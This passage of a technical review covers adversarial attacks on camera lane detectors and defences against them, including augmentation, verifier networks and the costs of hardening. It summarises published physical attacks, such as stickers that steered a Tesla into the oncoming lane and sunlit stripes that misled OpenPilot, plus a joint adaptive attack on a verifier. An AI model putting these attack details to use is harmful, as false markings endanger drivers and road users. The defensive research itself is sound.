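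$$M(x,y) = \mathrm{relu}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k(x,y)\Big), \qquad w_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{relu}\Big(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

*A*ᵏ is one of the network's internal feature maps, ℒ is the lane detection loss, and the α values weight the gradients at each position. Relu replaces negative numbers with zero. *M* is therefore high where features that strongly influence the loss are active.

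The method then selects regions and mixes them into the training images:

1. Keep only hard examples, meaning images on which the detector's accuracy or F1 score is below the dataset average.
2. Blur the attention map and keep the areas above a threshold.
3. Discard small areas.
4. Compare the remaining areas with the labeled lanes, and keep those that hardly overlap with them.
5. Cut out the smallest rectangle around each one and store it.
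6. Blend a randomly chosen rectangle into each training image, at a position that depends on where the labeled lanes are.

For example, if the detector focuses on the shadow of a fence and misses the lane line beside it, the software stores the shadow and adds it to other scenes. The fourth step also lets the lane labels stay as they are, because a rectangle that hardly overlaps any lane adds little unlabeled paint to the new image.

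The method is augmentation rather than adversarial training. Although it uses a trained network's mistakes, it does not optimize the stored regions and, as described, does not update them while training continues.

AAM++, the extended version that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, also collects regions where the network's attention is low. It blends high-attention regions into low-attention parts of the training image, and vice versa. The attention thresholds are 0.6 for high and 0.4 for low, and the mixing ratio is 0.5. Changing any of these settings shifted LaneATT's accuracy by no more than about 0.6 points.

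Both versions were used to train LaneATT and UltraFast, each with a ResNet-18 backbone, on 40,000 clean images from the CARLA simulator. The test set has 50,292 images. Most contain natural illusions such as shadows, reflections, cracks, repairs and tire marks, and the rest show the same scenes without the illusions. The 2024 method raised average accuracy on the illusions by 3.76 points, and AAM++ raised it by 4.23. Without either method, the illusions lowered the two detectors' accuracy by an average of 4.9 points, so the gain from AAM++ was equal to most of that loss.

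Other augmentations helped less. Cutout, pasted objects, color changes and MixUp, which blends two whole images, typically gained less than 1.5 points each. In the 2024 tests, adversarial training with PGD lowered accuracy by 1.45 points, which again suggests that resistance to faint changes across the whole image does not protect against large, visible patterns. AAM++ also did best under snow, blur and other general disturbances, in several cases by one to two points.

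The main text of both papers does not specify where the hard examples came from. If they came from the clean training images, the detector learned to handle illusions that were not in its training data. The gain would be much less impressive if they came from the test images, because the detector would then have trained on pieces of the same illusions used to test it.

Zhang and colleagues also explicitly exclude patterns designed to mislead lane detectors, such as the dirty road patch, from their illusions. The closest category to such a patch is road damage, which includes repairs and tire marks. It lowered the accuracy of the seven detectors in the 2026 benchmark by 2.59 points on average, compared with 7.20 for shadows. But when OpenPilot drove through a simulated scene with tire marks, the car hit a wall. The 2026 paper describes no drives with a detector trained with AAM++, so it is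 unknown whether the training that improved image scores would also have kept a car in its lane.

### Random dirt and optimized dirt

An optimized pattern does more damage than a random one because the effects of its pixel changes add up. Suppose a patch has 10,000 pixels, and changing any one of them by a fixed amount moves the detected lane one unit to the left or right. An attacker who chooses every change to push left moves the lane 10,000 units. If the changes are random and independent, most cancel out, and the lane typically moves only √10,000, or 100 units. Real networks are not linear and neighboring pixels in real dirt resemble each other, so the gap will be different in practice, but random dirt still has no systematic tendency to push the lane in one direction.

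*Off the Rails* compares random and optimized patches on four networks that plan a car's route. The software placed each patch on the vehicles ahead, not on the road, and sized it to cover half of each vehicle's outline. The networks had not been specifically trained to resist patches. The table shows the average collision rate over all the recorded drives.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
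|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.30% | 2.15% | 13.56% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.34% | 9.24% | 10.68% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.59% | 2.60% | 9.12% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.69% | 0.73% | 2.90% |

The optimized patches raised the collision rate of every planner, while the random ones caused no systematic degradation. The one exception was on a drive that the researchers examined separately, where DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 16.7% to 25% with a random patch, although the paper's text describes the rates as unchanged. All the rates on that drive are multiples of one-twelfth, so the increase was probably one extra collision in 12 scenes.

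If a random pattern barely affects the network's output, it barely affects the loss either. Training on the patterned image changes the weights in almost the same way as training on the clean one, so the network learns little about resisting patches. This would explain why random patterns gave Rao and colleagues' CIFAR10 classifier almost no protection.

Synthetic dirt could plausibly work better than random patterns did on CIFAR10. A dirty road patch has to pass for real dirt, so it shares its colors and rough texture with the synthetic stains. A detector that has learned to give such surfaces less weight might also resist some optimized patches. Training on random patterns gave the road-sign classifier of Rao and colleagues some protection, though far less than training on optimized patches.

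*Off the Rails* suggests that augmentation may have partly protected GTRS-Aug, because this planner's overall driving score fell the least on a single drive. But over all the drives, its score fell by 7.4%, more than the scores of two of the other three planners. These results are weak evidence that augmentation protected the planner, especially since the planners also differ in design.

None of these studies trained a lane detector on random dirt and then attacked it with an optimized road patch. *Securing the Lane* reports a benefit from Gaussian noise, which is different from dirt. Evidence from other tasks suggests that random dirt alone would give little protection. Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of the same detector for equally long, one on clean images, one with random dirt and one with optimized patches. They could then optimize new road patches against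 each copy. The dirt should match the optimized patches in size, brightness and position, so that only the pattern differs.

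## Training detectors to reject false lane markings

A dirty patch can mislead a network while a human driver still sees where the lane runs, but a painted false line looks real to people too, because it has the color, width and sharp edges of any other marking. To reject it, the network has to learn from context which lines bound a lane, for example by checking whether a line runs parallel to its neighbors and leaves a lane of normal width.

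### Attacks with stickers, paint and sunlight

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attacks on a Tesla's lane detection. The researchers first tried to make a real line disappear, but this took patches that a driver would notice. They then put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the car followed them into the oncoming lane. They suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and hidden lines, and that this might also lead it to accept marks that were never part of a line. This is a guess about Tesla's training data, but if it is right, augmentation that hides parts of real lines could make false markings more effective.

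Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, searched for such marks automatically. They found where a Tesla Model S stores its camera images and detected lines, which let them add a mark to an image and read the result. The search favored marks that a driver would hardly see but that produced a strong line in the output. On five images, the best marks were 1 to 5 centimeters wide, 59 to 133 centimeters long and only 7 to 28 gray levels brighter than the ground. When the researchers put white stickers 1 centimeter wide at a crossroads, the car swerved 5.1 meters and continued in the oncoming lane. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behavior and replied that drivers must still pay full attention.

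Both road tests took place where the real lines stop. Sato and Chen point out in *WIP* (2022), a short version of their 2021 study, that lane centering is generally not meant to work there. They tested their own false lines on simulated highways where the real lines were still visible. Their search adjusted only the start, end and width of a white line, and it didn't need access to the detector's weights. The line diverted the car to one side or the other in 95% of scenarios with LaneATT, 93% with UltraFast, 70% with SCNN and 48% with PolyLaneNet.

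PolyLaneNet is less resistant than its result suggests. Lines optimized against LaneATT diverted PolyLaneNet in 90% of scenarios, so the search against PolyLaneNet had missed lines that work. Sato and Chen suggest that UltraFast may rely too much on local features, while SCNN may use more of the scene, including the usually parallel layout of lane lines. This explanation is tentative because they tested only one detector of each type.

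A false marking can also consist of light. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) introduced the Negative Shadow attack, in which the attacker puts up a canopy on private property beside the road. The canopy casts a shadow on the road, and sunlight through two long slots in the canopy forms two bright stripes inside the shadow. Three detectors, CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet, consistently detected such stripes as lane markings when the stripes were about as wide as real markings, more than 10 meters long and at an angle of less than 15 degrees.

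A single false stripe did not divert OpenPilot 0.9.5 in the CARLA simulator. The system detected it as a lane line, but the car soon returned to following the real lines or the curb. Two parallel stripes looked like a complete lane, and the car followed them. With stripes 35 meters long, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on average across three scenarios: a missed left turn, a head-on collision and a drift off the road. Training a network to rely on parallel lines could therefore backfire if the attacker adds two parallel stripes.

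The researchers also tested a real Honda Civic running OpenPilot, which followed the stripes into cardboard barriers. The marked lane was 1.6 meters wide, less than half the width of a highway lane, so the test is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on ordinary roads. Adding noise to the camera images or blurring them stopped almost none of the attacks that had fooled the detectors. A Kalman filter, which tracks each line from frame to frame, stopped 58.5 to 68.0% of them. The researchers did not try training a detector on the stripes.

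### Labeling false lines as background

To train against false markings, a developer can draw extra lines on the training images and leave the labels for the true lines unchanged. The software can composite the extra lines like synthetic stains, but with the color, width and wear of real paint. For a segmentation network, the developer labels the false line's pixels as background. A row-wise network must still choose the true line's position in each row, and an anchor-based network must give a low probability to any candidate that follows the false line.

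The false lines have to differ from real ones in some way that the network can detect. Suppose the training images contain 1,000 lines that look identical, including their surroundings, and 600 are false. As with the synthetic stains, the network learns to predict the share of real lines, so it gives each line a 0.4 probability of being real. If the detector reports only lines above 0.5, it will miss all 400 real ones. The developer should therefore place false lines where the context shows that they are false, such as at an angle across a lane or leading into a curb.

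The network might also learn to recognize lines drawn by software rather than false lines. If every false line is synthetic and every true line comes from a photograph, the network can separate them by small differences in texture. It would then accept an attacker's painted line, because real paint lacks the synthetic texture. One remedy is to draw some of the true lines with the same software. *Generating All the Roads to Rome* (2019) describes a suitable technique, which removes the markings from a photographed road, places synthetic ones at random and creates matching labels. Its synthetic markings all count as true lines, so a developer would have to add the false ones.

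Training on false lines drawn at random is data augmentation. Adversarial training would need to search for the most misleading line. That search could be much smaller than the search for a patch, because a straight line on the road has only five parameters (two coordinates for each end, and a width).

### Temporary and repainted lines

At roadworks, the correct lines can look false because temporary lines may cut at an angle across old paint that is still visible. A network that has learned to treat any line that conflicts with the other markings as background may ignore the temporary lines and steer the car into the roadworks. It could make a similar mistake where a road crew has moved a lane and the old line still shows faintly.

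Developers can reduce this risk by including photographs of real roadworks, with the temporary lines labeled as lanes, and by measuring accuracy on such roads separately. The network could then learn to use cones and signs as context. However, an attacker can copy a temporary line exactly. If nothing else in the image differs, the network cannot learn to accept the original and reject the copy, however the images are labeled. The car would need information from outside the image, and Jing and colleagues recommend using sensors such as GPS and radar to detect when it has entered the oncoming lane.

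Existing labels can also omit real lines. *YOLinO* (2021) shows a TuSimple image in which annotators marked three lines although at least four are visible. Training on such images teaches a network to ignore real paint for no visible reason. They also distort test scores, because finding the fourth line counts as a false positive. A hardened detector could therefore appear to improve on TuSimple just by reporting fewer real lines.

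### Evidence from related training

No one appears to have trained a lane detector on false lines labeled as background, tested it against a false-marking attack, and published the results. Jing and colleagues proposed adding images with their marks to the training data but did not test this.

The closest work, Xie and Huang's *Automatically Generating High-Precision Simulated Road Networking in Traffic Scenario* (2025), deals with ordinary roads. They built a dataset of street-view images for mapping city roads. It includes negative examples from places without lane lines, such as intersections, and follows set rules for labeling yellow grids. Annotators left out lines on the far side of a barrier. Xie and Huang say these measures reduce false detections, but they do not compare their network with one trained without these measures.

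Detectors can learn to reject some road markings that aren't lane lines. In the examples shown in *LaneNet* (2018), which describes a different network from the two-branch LaneNet, the detector never mistook a road arrow for a lane line. The researchers attribute this to the large area of road that the network takes into account. But arrows are easier to reject than false lines because they are shaped differently from lane lines.

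Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on pieces of shadows, tire marks and other natural patterns, some of which resemble markings. Before this training, the patterns lowered detectors' accuracy by 5.27 points on average and their F1 score by 10.49. False lines may explain part of the gap between the two drops, because reporting an extra line lowers the F1 score but not TuSimple's accuracy measure. Any test of training against false markings should therefore measure both accuracy and the number of false lines.

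### The Berkeley verifier

In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, left the lane detector unchanged and trained a small second network to check its output. This verifier classifies each detected line as real or fake. The system discards the fakes before they can affect the steering, but it does not recover the true lines.

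The verifier does not see the whole road. For each detected line, the software prepares a straightened strip of the image:

1. Fit a third-degree polynomial to the line's points.
2. At each pixel along this curve, cut out a short row of pixels centered on the curve and angled according to its slope.
3. Rotate these rows until they are level, stack them and resize the result to 128 × 40 pixels.

A real line becomes a straight stripe along the middle of the strip, even if the road curves. If the detector reports a line where there is no paint, the strip shows mostly asphalt.

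The real lines in the verifier's training data came from TuSimple's labels. The software drew the fakes as curves that start on a real line near the car and drift away from it farther ahead. It can generate any number of these, so the two classes were unbalanced. Xu, Ju and Wagner dealt with this by using focal loss, which concentrates training on the difficult strips. In its usual form, focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class. With γ = 2, an example at *p* = 0.9 keeps 1% of its ordinary loss, while one at *p* = 0.5 keeps 25%.

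They also trained the verifier adversarially, penalizing missed fakes more than rejected real lines. The finished network has two convolutional layers and one linear layer. Adding it slowed the system only from 29.8 to 27 frames a second. A purely linear verifier missed 88 to 97% of the fake lines.

### Results under static and adaptive attacks

The tests used the two-branch LaneNet, without any hardening, on TuSimple images. The attacker tried to make it report a fake line of the attacker's choice in one of three ways:

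- **A bounded attack** changes any pixel in the image by up to 8/255.
- **A fixed-size patch** covers 100 × 100 pixels, like a sticker on the camera lens.
- **A variable-size patch** shrinks with distance, like a sheet about three feet square lying on the road.

The static attacks target only LaneNet, while the adaptive ones also target the verifier. Xu, Ju and Wagner set the verifier's threshold to reject 5% of real lines on a validation set. In the table, overlap is the intersection over union between the detected lines and the attacker's target.

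| Attack | Fake lines missed | Real lines rejected | Overlap without verifier | Overlap with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, static | 3.9% | 4.0% | 0.720 | 0.031 |
| Bounded, adaptive | 9.8% | 4.3% | 0.720 | 0.046 |
| Fixed-size patch, static | 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.205 | 0.001 |
| Fixed-size patch, adaptive | 0.5% | 4.2% | 0.205 | 0.001 |
| Variable-size patch, static | 1.7% | 5.3% | 0.082 | 0.002 |
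| Variable-size patch, adaptive | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.082 | 0.002 |

The verifier did best against patches, but the patch attacks were weak. A patch changed LaneNet's output only near the patch itself, so it could not produce the whole target line. To make the attack more stable, Xu, Ju and Wagner cut the strip along the attacker's intended line instead of the line that LaneNet reported. Much of each strip probably showed unaltered road, which would have made the fake easy to spot. The patches were also far smaller than a dirty road patch.

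The results also depend on how many real lines the verifier is allowed to reject. The next table shows the share of fake lines it missed at four settings.

| Real lines rejected | Bounded, static | Bounded, adaptive | Fixed-size patch, adaptive | Variable-size patch, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
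| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Rejecting 5% of real lines affects far more than 5% of frames. If a frame contains four lines and the verifier rejects each one independently, the chance of losing at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.185,$$

or 18.5%. At 20 frames a second, this would affect nearly four frames every second. A 1% rejection rate would cut the share to 3.9% of frames, but the verifier would then miss about half of the fake lines in an adaptive bounded attack.

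In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. The verifier may reject the same worn line in frame after frame. Fewer frames would then lose a line, but the gaps would last longer. Xu, Ju and Wagner did not connect the system to a simulated car, and they leave open how a car should respond when the verifier rejects a line.

### The two-stage adaptive attack

An adaptive attacker has to fool both LaneNet and the verifier. Xu, Ju and Wagner could not pass gradients from the verifier back through the straightening step, so they split the attack in two:

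1. Alter the image until LaneNet reports the chosen fake line.
2. Cut out and straighten the strip along that line, alter it until the verifier accepts it as real, and copy the changes back to their original places in the image.

The second stage does not take LaneNet into account, so it may undo some of the first stage's changes. When the researchers repeated the two stages up to four times, the verifier missed only 4.4% of the fake lines, compared with 9.8% after a single pass. They concluded that repeating the first stage harmed the second more than it helped the overall attack.

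A joint attack would avoid this conflict by optimizing one set of changes δ against both networks:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; L_{\text{lane}}(x+\delta,\, c) + \lambda\, L_{\text{ver}}\big(S_c(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here *c* is the attacker's chosen line, and *S*𝒸 cuts out and straightens the strip along it. The first loss is low when LaneNet detects *c* as a lane, and the second when the verifier accepts the strip. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

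Gradients can pass through the straightening step if the attacker fixes *c* in advance. The software then reads pixels from known positions and interpolates between them, and both operations are differentiable. Fixing *c* is reasonable for the bounded attack because Xu, Ju and Wagner found that the fake line and its target had almost identical strips after the usual cleanup.

The joint search could find any altered image that the two-stage attack can produce within the same bound, as well as others that work better against both networks. In practice, it might get stuck on a poor solution. Xu, Ju and Wagner leave a differentiable adaptive attack to future work, so a stronger attacker may well get more than 9.8% of fake lines past the verifier.

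### Painted lines and the verifier

None of these attacks used a painted false line, and the verifier might accept one. The fakes it was trained on are curves that leave the paint and run across asphalt, so it can do well by checking whether a marking runs along the whole curve. A painted false line would pass that check. The narrow strip also leaves out most of the context that could expose a false line, such as the other lane lines and the direction of the road.

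Xu, Ju and Wagner suggest designing the fake markings used in training with particular attacks in mind. Training on strips of thin stickers could help against the marks that fooled the Tesla, since a line 1 centimeter wide is much narrower than a real marking. The verifier would probably also need the positions of all the detected lines and a wider view of the road to reject full-width painted lines or a pair of sunlit stripes.

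## What hardening costs on ordinary roads

The Berkeley verifier has an obvious drawback, which is that the car loses every real lane line the verifier rejects. Hardening a detector by training can also make it worse on ordinary roads, but this is harder to notice because the loss may be small on average and occur mostly where the lane lines are already hard to see.

### Why robustness can lower accuracy

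Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and *d* + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

With *p* = 0.95, the first feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the others is almost pure noise, but with 10,000 of them and η = 0.03, their average has a mean 0.03 on the correct side of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of that average is therefore right 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training favors the weak features.

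An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves that average to 0.03 on the wrong side, which reduces the same classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The change is far too small to flip the first feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. This robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, on this task, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most δ*p*/(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19% under attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict between the two accuracies lies in the task itself.

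In lane detection, the strong feature might be the edge of fresh white paint, and the weak features might be faint texture differences that help locate a worn line. A hardened detector that ignored the weak features would do well on fresh paint but badly on worn paint. This is only an analogy, and Bond and Lingg object that the constructed task is a single, contrived example.

### Natural error and boundary error

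Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the TRADES loss, describe the conflict by splitting a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error *R*nat is the share of clean inputs the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error *R*bdy is the share it gets right but that an allowed change could push across the decision boundary. If a network misclassifies 10 of 100 clean images and an attacker can flip 30 of the other 90, the error under attack is 40%.

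Reducing natural error can increase boundary error, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into short stretches of length ε, with labels that alternate between positive and negative. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a stretch with the opposite label, so an attacker can always succeed. A classifier that labels every point positive has no boundary error but is wrong half the time. The first term of the TRADES loss reduces natural error, and the second reduces boundary error.

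### When attack images act as extra data

Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues trained classifiers on datasets of different sizes and found that adversarial training helped with small ones, especially for handwritten digits. The altered images acted as extra examples and trained the network to ignore changes that do not matter. As the datasets grew, this benefit shrank, and the robust classifiers eventually became less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones.

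This supports Bond and Lingg's explanation for why they found no loss with only 3,082 training images. According to *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, CULane has about 88,000, which is about 29 times as many. The same training might well lower clean accuracy on CULane.

### Clean results for lane detectors

An earlier lane study, *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (2019), trained networks to predict the center of the car's lane, then trained the best six for another ten epochs with a robust loss. Their average performance stayed similar, and in most cases an FGSM attack then needed larger changes to pixel values to move a correct prediction by 80 pixels.

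The table compares this result with the clean results of the other lane studies.

| Study | Method | Clean test | Effect on clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and Lingg | Adversarial training, whole image | 363 TuSimple images | F-measure 0.59 → 0.58 or 0.59; SBD 0.82 → 0.84 or 0.85 |
| *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* | Robust loss, whole image | TuSimple | "Similar" |
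| *Securing the Lane* | Adversarial training or Gaussian noise | MetaDrive simulator | No loss, but no figures in the abstract |
| Beihang University | Adversarial training and image cleaning | CULane | No clean figure in the abstract |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attention Area Mixing | CARLA simulator | 3.76-point gain, but on images with illusions |
| Wang and colleagues | Random boxes, shadows and glare | CULane | F-measure 76.0 → 76.5 |
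| *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* | Separate verifier | TuSimple | Set to reject 5% of real lines |

This is too little evidence to claim that hardening generally does not reduce performance on ordinary roads. Of the studies that used adversarial training, only Bond and Lingg's has scores on clean images in the table, and those come from 363 images. The largest clean test, on CULane, involved simple augmentation and no attack.

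The choice of dataset also makes a finding of no loss more likely. *ElasticLaneNet* (2023) describes TuSimple as mainly highways in good light. An ordinary LaneATT detector scores 96.8% on it but only 75.0% on CULane. In the TRADES experiments, increasing the weight on robustness, β, from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points on handwritten digits, an easy dataset, but by 9.6 points on CIFAR10, a harder one.

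Image metrics can also overstate how much hardening harms driving. In tests by Sato and Chen, PolyLaneNet's clean accuracy was 16 points below that of the other detectors, although its lines looked well aligned to a human. A hardened detector could similarly lose image accuracy and still steer the car well.

### How an average hides losses on difficult roads

Suppose a test set consists mostly of clear, straight lanes, and hardening makes the detector slightly better on those but much worse on the rest. The numbers below are invented.

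| Type of lane | Share of test set | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and straight | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| Worn | 4% | 80% | 70% |
| Curved | 4% | 85% | 75% |
| Partly hidden | 2% | 70% | 55% |
| Weighted average | 100% | 95.3% | 95.1% |

Average accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, but accuracy falls by 10 points on worn and curved lanes and by 15 on partly hidden ones. A larger test set would make the average more precise but would not reveal these larger losses. In a test of 363 images, 2% is about seven images, too few to measure the loss on partly hidden lanes even if the researchers reported it separately.

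Uneven losses of this kind occur in other tasks. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes research in which adversarial training produced large differences in accuracy between groups of data. Lane studies should therefore report accuracy on clean images for each type of road, which CULane's categories make possible.

### Distance estimation in OpenPilot

The remaining evidence comes from other driving networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* retrained OpenPilot's Supercombo network to estimate the distance to the car in front. The training set contained 2,400 video frames from each of four attacks that altered the part of the image showing that car. The researchers apparently computed these frames in advance, which would make the method augmentation rather than adversarial training.

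The table shows the average distance error in meters. Negative errors mean the network underestimated the distance. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and CAP-Attack updates a patch from frame to frame.

| Alteration | 0–20 m, original | 0–20 m, retrained | 60–80 m, original | 60–80 m, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −43.04 |
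| FGSM | 18.34 | 4.17 | 4.65 | 0.16 |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 | 5.84 | 8.49 | 1.47 |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 | 4.89 | 6.83 | 0.79 |

Retraining greatly reduced errors under attack at close range. But with random noise instead of an attack, the retrained network placed distant cars 43 meters too close on average. With that error, a car 70 meters ahead would seem to be 27 meters away, and the system might brake unnecessarily.

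The researchers attribute this to training having improved performance at close range but worsened it at longer distances. That does not fit the rest of the table, where the retrained network also did better at 60 to 80 meters under the other three attacks. The −43.04 may reflect a peculiarity of one training run or an error in the table. The study gives no distance errors on clean frames after retraining, so the errors under noise are the closest substitute. Positive and negative errors also cancel in these averages, so a value near zero does not guarantee accurate estimates.

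The loss was clearer for a stop-sign detector in the same study. When trained only on images with physical-style patches, the detector had a mean average precision of 55.1% under Gaussian noise, compared with 70.5% for the original detector. Training on one kind of patch can evidently make a network more sensitive to ordinary disturbances.

### End-to-end driving networks

In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) hardened two networks, UniAD and VAD, that plan a route from camera images. Their method, MA2T, adds adversarial noise to the images and to the data passed between the network's modules, such as those for tracking and mapping. It sets the noise to raise the modules' total loss, and adjusts each module's weight in that loss during training.

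The table gives the planned route's average error in meters over the next three seconds, on the nuScenes driving dataset. AutoAttack is a collection of strong attacks. The standard methods are four common forms of adversarial training that alter only the images.

| Training | UniAD, clean | UniAD, AutoAttack | VAD, clean | VAD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.08 | 2.55 | 0.73 | 1.35 |
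| Standard methods | 1.38–1.46 | 2.15–2.68 | 1.14–1.28 | 1.42–1.48 |
| MA2T | 1.28 | 1.78 | 1.08 | 1.24 |

MA2T increased UniAD's clean error by 0.20 meters and reduced its error under attack by 0.77 meters. For VAD, it increased the clean error by 0.35 meters and reduced the error under attack by only 0.11 meters. The standard methods increased VAD's error in both conditions.

If *q* is the share of driving that is under attack, hardening lowers the average error only when

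$$q > \frac{\text{clean cost}}{\text{clean cost} + \text{gain under attack}}$$

This gives 21% for UniAD and 76% for VAD. Real attacks are surely much rarer, so hardening would increase both networks' average error. It could still be worthwhile if it prevented a few crashes, because one large error can matter more than many small ones.

VAD's clean result calls for some caution because the hardened network's error was 1.08 meters on clean images but only 0.89 meters under a PGD attack, and an attack should not improve the route. The researchers tested both networks in the CARLA simulator but did not report how the hardened versions drove without an attack.

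### Object detection and false positives

Making an object detector less likely to miss objects under attack can also make it report more objects that aren't there. A stop sign with an adversarial patch often still produces a weak detection, which the software discards because its confidence is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold recovers the sign but also lets through false detections on ordinary roads. Lane detection has a similar tradeoff, since a lower threshold might recover a suppressed lane line but also make the detector mistake a tar seam for one.

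*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this without training on attacks. A second network generates ten slightly different versions of the detector for each frame, and each version receives the image with its pixels shuffled differently. A patch rarely affects all ten equally, so their confidence scores for an attacked object vary widely, while their scores for ordinary false detections tend to vary less. AdROD-I, the version that always runs all ten detectors, keeps a weak detection only if it is among the ten detections whose scores vary most.

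The table shows clean performance on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the success of a patch designed to hide stop signs.

| Detector | Mean average precision, clean | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.562 | 72.8% |
| Adversarially trained on stop signs | 0.539 | 19.0% |
| AdROD, keeping every detection | 0.424 | 19.5% |
| AdROD-I | 0.541 | 19.5% |

Keeping every detection from all ten versions gave good protection but produced many false positives. A more selective rule recovered most of the lost precision with the same protection, so most of the initial loss came from how the software combined the detections.

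Adversarial training reduced clean precision about as much as AdROD-I did and protected stop signs similarly well, but it protected other objects less well. A patch on a car succeeded 61.4% of the time against the detector adversarially trained on stop signs and 24.7% of the time against AdROD-I. In simulated drives without an attack, the car using AdROD stopped safely at every speed tested, from 20 to 40 kilometers per hour.

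On a small onboard computer, AdROD-I processed 5.4 frames a second, compared with 66.9 for the original detector. A lane detector this slow would miss most of OpenPilot's 20 frames a second. A second version, AdROD-II, avoids most of the delay by starting the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. Adversarial training adds no delay because it changes only the network's weights.

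### Three settings that control the trade-off

A developer can choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. One way is to change the mix of clean and attacked images in training:

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{clean}} + w\,L_{\text{attacked}}$$

A higher *w* gives more weight to resisting the attack. Tsipras and colleagues trained on both clean and attacked images and still found lower accuracy on the clean ones.

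With TRADES, the developer adjusts β, and each increase adds less robustness than the last. On CIFAR10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by 18.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only a third as much robustness and lowered clean accuracy by slightly more than the first increase did.

The third setting is the strength of the training attack. Tsipras and colleagues found that stronger attacks reduced clean accuracy further when they trained on the full dataset. Stronger attacks also do not always increase robustness. UniAD's error under attack rose from 1.72 to 1.84 meters when the MA2T researchers doubled the noise in the camera images during training, and to 2.08 meters when they halved it.

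### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To measure how much hardening hurts performance on ordinary roads, researchers should compare hardened and standard detectors with the same design, starting weights, training images and amount of training. In the 2019 lane study, the hardened networks trained for ten extra epochs that the originals apparently did not get, which could have hidden a loss. Bond and Lingg gave every method long training runs, but trained about 220 networks with FBF and 180 with standard training. Picking the best network from a larger group gives a small advantage, so reporting the average and spread of an equal number of runs for each method would be better.

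The clean test should use the same images and confidence threshold for every detector, with separate results for worn, curved and partly hidden lanes. It should also include drives without attacks.

A detector may keep its clean accuracy only because training did not make it robust, so it must be tested with a strong attack. Croce and colleagues combined several attacks designed for segmentation and found that some adversarially trained networks had little or no robustness. Each detector needs its own adaptive attack, but the patch size and number of optimization steps should be the same for all detectors.

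Researchers should compare hardening methods at the same clean accuracy. Suppose one detector is 94% accurate on clean roads and an attack succeeds against it 30% of the time, while another is 92% accurate with an attack success rate of 20%. Neither is clearly better. If the developer increases β for the first until its clean accuracy is also 92%, and the attack success rate falls to 15%, the first method offers more protection at that accuracy.

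## Whether a re-optimized patch defeats the hardened detector

A patch may fail against a hardened detector only because the attacker optimized it against the original weights, which training has since changed. An attacker who has the new weights can compute new gradients and use them to search for a different patch.

A very simplified network shows how this can happen. Suppose a patch changes two pixels by *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1, and the network moves the detected lane by 4*a* + *b* units. The best patch sets both to 1 and moves the lane 5 units. The developer trains on that patch until the shift becomes 2.5*a* − 2*b*. The old patch now moves the lane only 0.5 units, but a new one with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1 moves it 4.5. Adversarial training recomputes the patches as training proceeds to prevent this, but each search for a patch is short, and a longer one may still find a weakness.

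The same thing can happen to attack success rates. In this invented example, a developer tests patches in 100 scenarios:

| Test | Attack success rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| Original detector | 80% |
| Hardened detector, old patches (static attack) | 20% |
| Hardened detector, new patches (adaptive attack) | 65% |

Judging by the static attack, training lowered the success rate by 60 points. The adaptive attack shows that it lowered the rate by only 15. The attacker has recovered

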